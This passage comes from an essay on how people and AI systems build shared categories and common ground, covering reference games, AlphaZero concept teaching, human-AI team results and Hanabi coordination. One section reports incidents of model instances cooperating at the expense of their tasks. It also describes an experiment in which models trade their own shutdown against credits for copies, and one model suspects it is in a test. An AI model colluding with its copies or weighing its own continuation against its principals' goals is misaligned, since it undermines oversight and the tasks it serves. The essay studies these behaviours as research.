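The set-up may have caused part of the decline. GPT-5.2 had the text of earlier rounds but not the pictures, so it had an incomplete record of what its partner's words had referred to. In the follow-up experiment, Zeng and colleagues kept the earlier pictures available, and pairs of copies stayed accurate. But the follow-up differed in other ways too, so we can't be sure that the pictures were the reason.

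The follow-up mainly tested brevity, using copies of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. When instructed only to be informative but concise, both models kept using long descriptions. When explicitly instructed to use fewer words each round, GPT-5.2 wrote 63% less and GPT-5.5 wrote 76% less. GPT-5.5 went from about five words a basket to fewer than three, with 97.5% accuracy. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, such as the format of the answers. *TRACE* (2026), a paper from September, still calls models' failure to shorten their descriptions a known problem.

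People may shorten their descriptions because speaking takes effort. An enactivist could say that a model has no reason of its own to be brief because it never gets tired, but a designer can give it one. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes a method that rewards models for getting the listener to choose correctly and for using fewer words. Jones and colleagues report that models trained this way formed conventions with human listeners, although only the model spoke in that study.

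Asking for clarification is a separate skill. In "Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding" (2025), Omar Shaikh and colleagues analysed logs of conversations with AI assistants that are now old. The assistants were a third as likely as people to ask for clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request, and early misunderstandings predicted later breakdowns. Zeng and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in which Poelitz and colleagues had people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. The model sometimes failed to clarify what it meant when its partner asked, or kept an assumption after the partner had corrected it. People also adopted its expressions more often than it adopted theirs.

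One possible remedy is to track agreements explicitly. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) proposes a matcher that keeps separate records of the names partners have settled on, are still negotiating, and have ruled out. Such records would help with common ground even if the partners still saw the figures differently.

### Teaching people a machine's categories

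A machine may also have useful categories that people lack. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player, so it may distinguish types of position that grandmasters don't. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people some of these distinctions in "Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero" (2025).

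Researchers looked for patterns of activity in AlphaZero's network that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games, and if a weaker version of the program could learn it from example positions. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles of the same kind.

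All four grandmasters scored higher on the new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each stage had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra puzzle, and no comparison group practised without seeing the solutions. Still, the results suggest that people can learn a machine's categories from examples, even when the categories have no names. This supports the idea that agents can start with different categories and come to share them. It doesn't show that sharing them improves cooperation, because the grandmasters solved the puzzles alone.

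John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines need new words for such categories. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that encode it, until requests containing the word produce the intended behaviour. Their first examples controlled the length and variety of a model's answers. These words convey human categories to the machine, and it is harder to convey a machine's categories to people. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models are asked to invent concepts themselves. The models have to describe each new concept and use it to identify images more efficiently than rivals limited to ordinary language.

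In a follow-up, "Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization" (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain what their new words meant. Some of the explanations contained ordinary words that affected the model much as the new words did, for no reason a person would recognise. For example, asking for a "lack" answer could produce a short one, and someone who knows this can use the word without understanding why it works. Like a buzz that stands for red, "lack" then links two agents' behaviour without giving them the same category.

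### Whether people and AI do better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in "When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" (2024). People with AI usually did better than people alone. But they did worse, by about 0.23 standard deviations on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to lose when the task was to choose between given options, and did better when the task was to create something, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. (Davis and Rafner (2025), in *AI Drawing Partner*, describe drawing with an AI partner in enactive terms, as structural coupling, but their case study involves only one artist.)

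Two of the experiments show how much the results can vary. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Suppose that the two partners make mistakes independently, and that the person always knows which of them to believe. They would then fail only when both were wrong:

- hotel reviews: 1 − (0.45 × 0.27) ≈ 88%
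- birds: 1 − (0.19 × 0.27) ≈ 95%

The bird-watchers came fairly close to this ideal. The people judging reviews would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are good at a task are presumably also better at judging when to trust someone else's answer.

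Mismatched categories are a poor explanation for the loss on hotel reviews, since both partners were sorting the reviews into real and fake. The person's main difficulty was knowing when to rely on the AI. Closer agreement could reduce what the partners can achieve together. If the person were also wrong about every review that the AI got wrong, choosing between their answers could never beat the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear benefit from showing people the AI's explanations, though knowing what the AI responds to might still help people anticipate its mistakes.

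In newer experiments, people have to do more than accept or reject an answer. For a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models, and the rest used whatever source they liked. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than those who didn't. The people using models often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right condition from the model's suggestions.

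The models had the information they needed about the illnesses but not enough about the patient. A doctor would have asked more questions. This was a failure of common ground, and more medical categories wouldn't have prevented it.

Some people are also better than others at working with AI. In "Quantifying Human–AI Synergy" (2025), Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann analysed data from 667 people and found that those who were better at taking another's perspective did better with an AI partner, but not when they worked alone. This suggests that it helps to be able to work out what a partner needs to know, even if the partner is very unlike you.

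### Copies that work with copies

Agents with the same design can fail to cooperate well. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues reported in "'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" (2020) that one type of self-play agent scored about 24 points out of 25 with itself in Hanabi, a card game in which players work together but may give only limited hints. When they paired it with agents from separate runs of the same training method, the average score was below 3.

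The agents had the same design, the same goal and the same kind of information about the cards, but each training run had produced its own code. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. An agent that had learned a different code would misread this hint, just as the riders in Boston would have misread the signal if the lookout had reversed the lantern code.

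Copies of one language model come from the same training run, so they have the same habits. This may be why copies of GPT-5 did so well together in Jones and colleagues' game. Zeng and colleagues found that pairs of GPT-5.2 copies were more accurate than pairs of GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or with Claude Opus 4.5, but they ran each combination only once or twice, so this is weak evidence.

Copies might also be more willing to help each other. This became a practical concern in 2026, after incidents in which many instances of a model worked together, sometimes at the expense of their own tasks. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that a model might do this because it cares about its copies for their own sake, because they share its goals, or because it expects them to decide as it does.

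The researchers put models in a simulated economy to separate these explanations. Each model earns credits by doing tasks, pays 10 credits a round for upkeep, and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. Each round, it chooses between packages that give different amounts of credit or different tasks to itself and another model. The researchers vary how they describe the other model and whether others will find out what it chose.

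In two versions, the other model is an exact copy with the same memory of the conversation. The prompts differ only in calling the copy a "continuation" or a "fork". GPT-5.6 Sol was usually willing to be shut down if its continuation would gain 10,000 credits, but almost never if its fork would. Because the change of word doesn't make the copy any easier to predict, Perrault and Wilder interpret the difference as a sign of concern for whatever the model regards as close to itself. GPT-5.6 Sol was also more generous when future partners would see its choices, which suggests some interest in its reputation.

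Another version tested for mutual prediction by telling the model that the researchers would repeat the situation many times and score it by its average credits. A model that predicts its copies will choose as it does should then favour them, as in Hofstadter's argument that identical reasoners should cooperate. Instead, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 mostly became more selfish. Claude Fable 5.1, which had been generous to nearly every partner in the basic version, gave more weight to credits for its copies than to credits for other models. Perrault and Wilder regard this as consistent with reasoning about similar partners, and found no sign of such reasoning in the other two models.

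The experiment measures willingness to help. It doesn't test whether common categories help copies cooperate, because the other model makes no decision that they would have to coordinate. The experiment is also artificial, and GLM 5.3 mentioned in 19% of responses to the basic version that it might be in a test or simulation. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' choices depend heavily on how a task is framed, so the models may behave differently elsewhere.

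Similarity between AI systems could also help with coordination itself. Copies of a model that can't yet communicate might all choose the same place to leave messages. Either shared categories or mutual prediction could explain this, since the same folder would stand out to every copy, and each could predict that the others would choose it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a different model a record of where the copies had left messages before. If that model learned to find new messages as easily as the copies do, prediction would be enough without shared categories.

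### Four kinds of failure

We can classify many of these failures by asking what would have prevented them.

| What was missing | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A category | Grandmasters overlook a pattern that AlphaZero uses | Examples of the pattern |
| Common ground | A patient leaves out a symptom and the model doesn't ask | Questions, and a record of what the partners have established |
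| A common goal | An agent puts onions in someone's tomato soup | Finding out what the partner wants |
| A good prediction | A cook expects everyone to walk clockwise | Practice with varied partners, or observation of this one |

The reviewers who overruled a correct AI belong in the bottom row because they couldn't predict when it would be right. A few failures fit none of the rows. For example, GPT-5.2 described baskets in the wrong order because it had lost track of the task.

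Missing categories caused few of the clear failures, partly because of the tasks researchers chose. Researchers usually decide in advance what the objects are, whether onions, playing cards or 12 photographs of baskets, and make sure both partners can tell them apart. Missing categories would probably cause more trouble in a home, where nobody has listed the things that matter and a robot may come across a keepsake that it has no category for.

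The failure of people and GPT-5 in the tangram game is the hardest to classify. They may have seen the figures differently, or they may have been unable to build up common ground without asking questions. To find out, researchers could take two steps that Jones and colleagues did not: have each partner sort the figures by similarity before the game, and allow questions in half of the games. If the pairs who sorted alike did better even when they could ask questions, that would point to differences in how partners categorized the figures. If questions closed the gap, that would point to difficulty building common ground.
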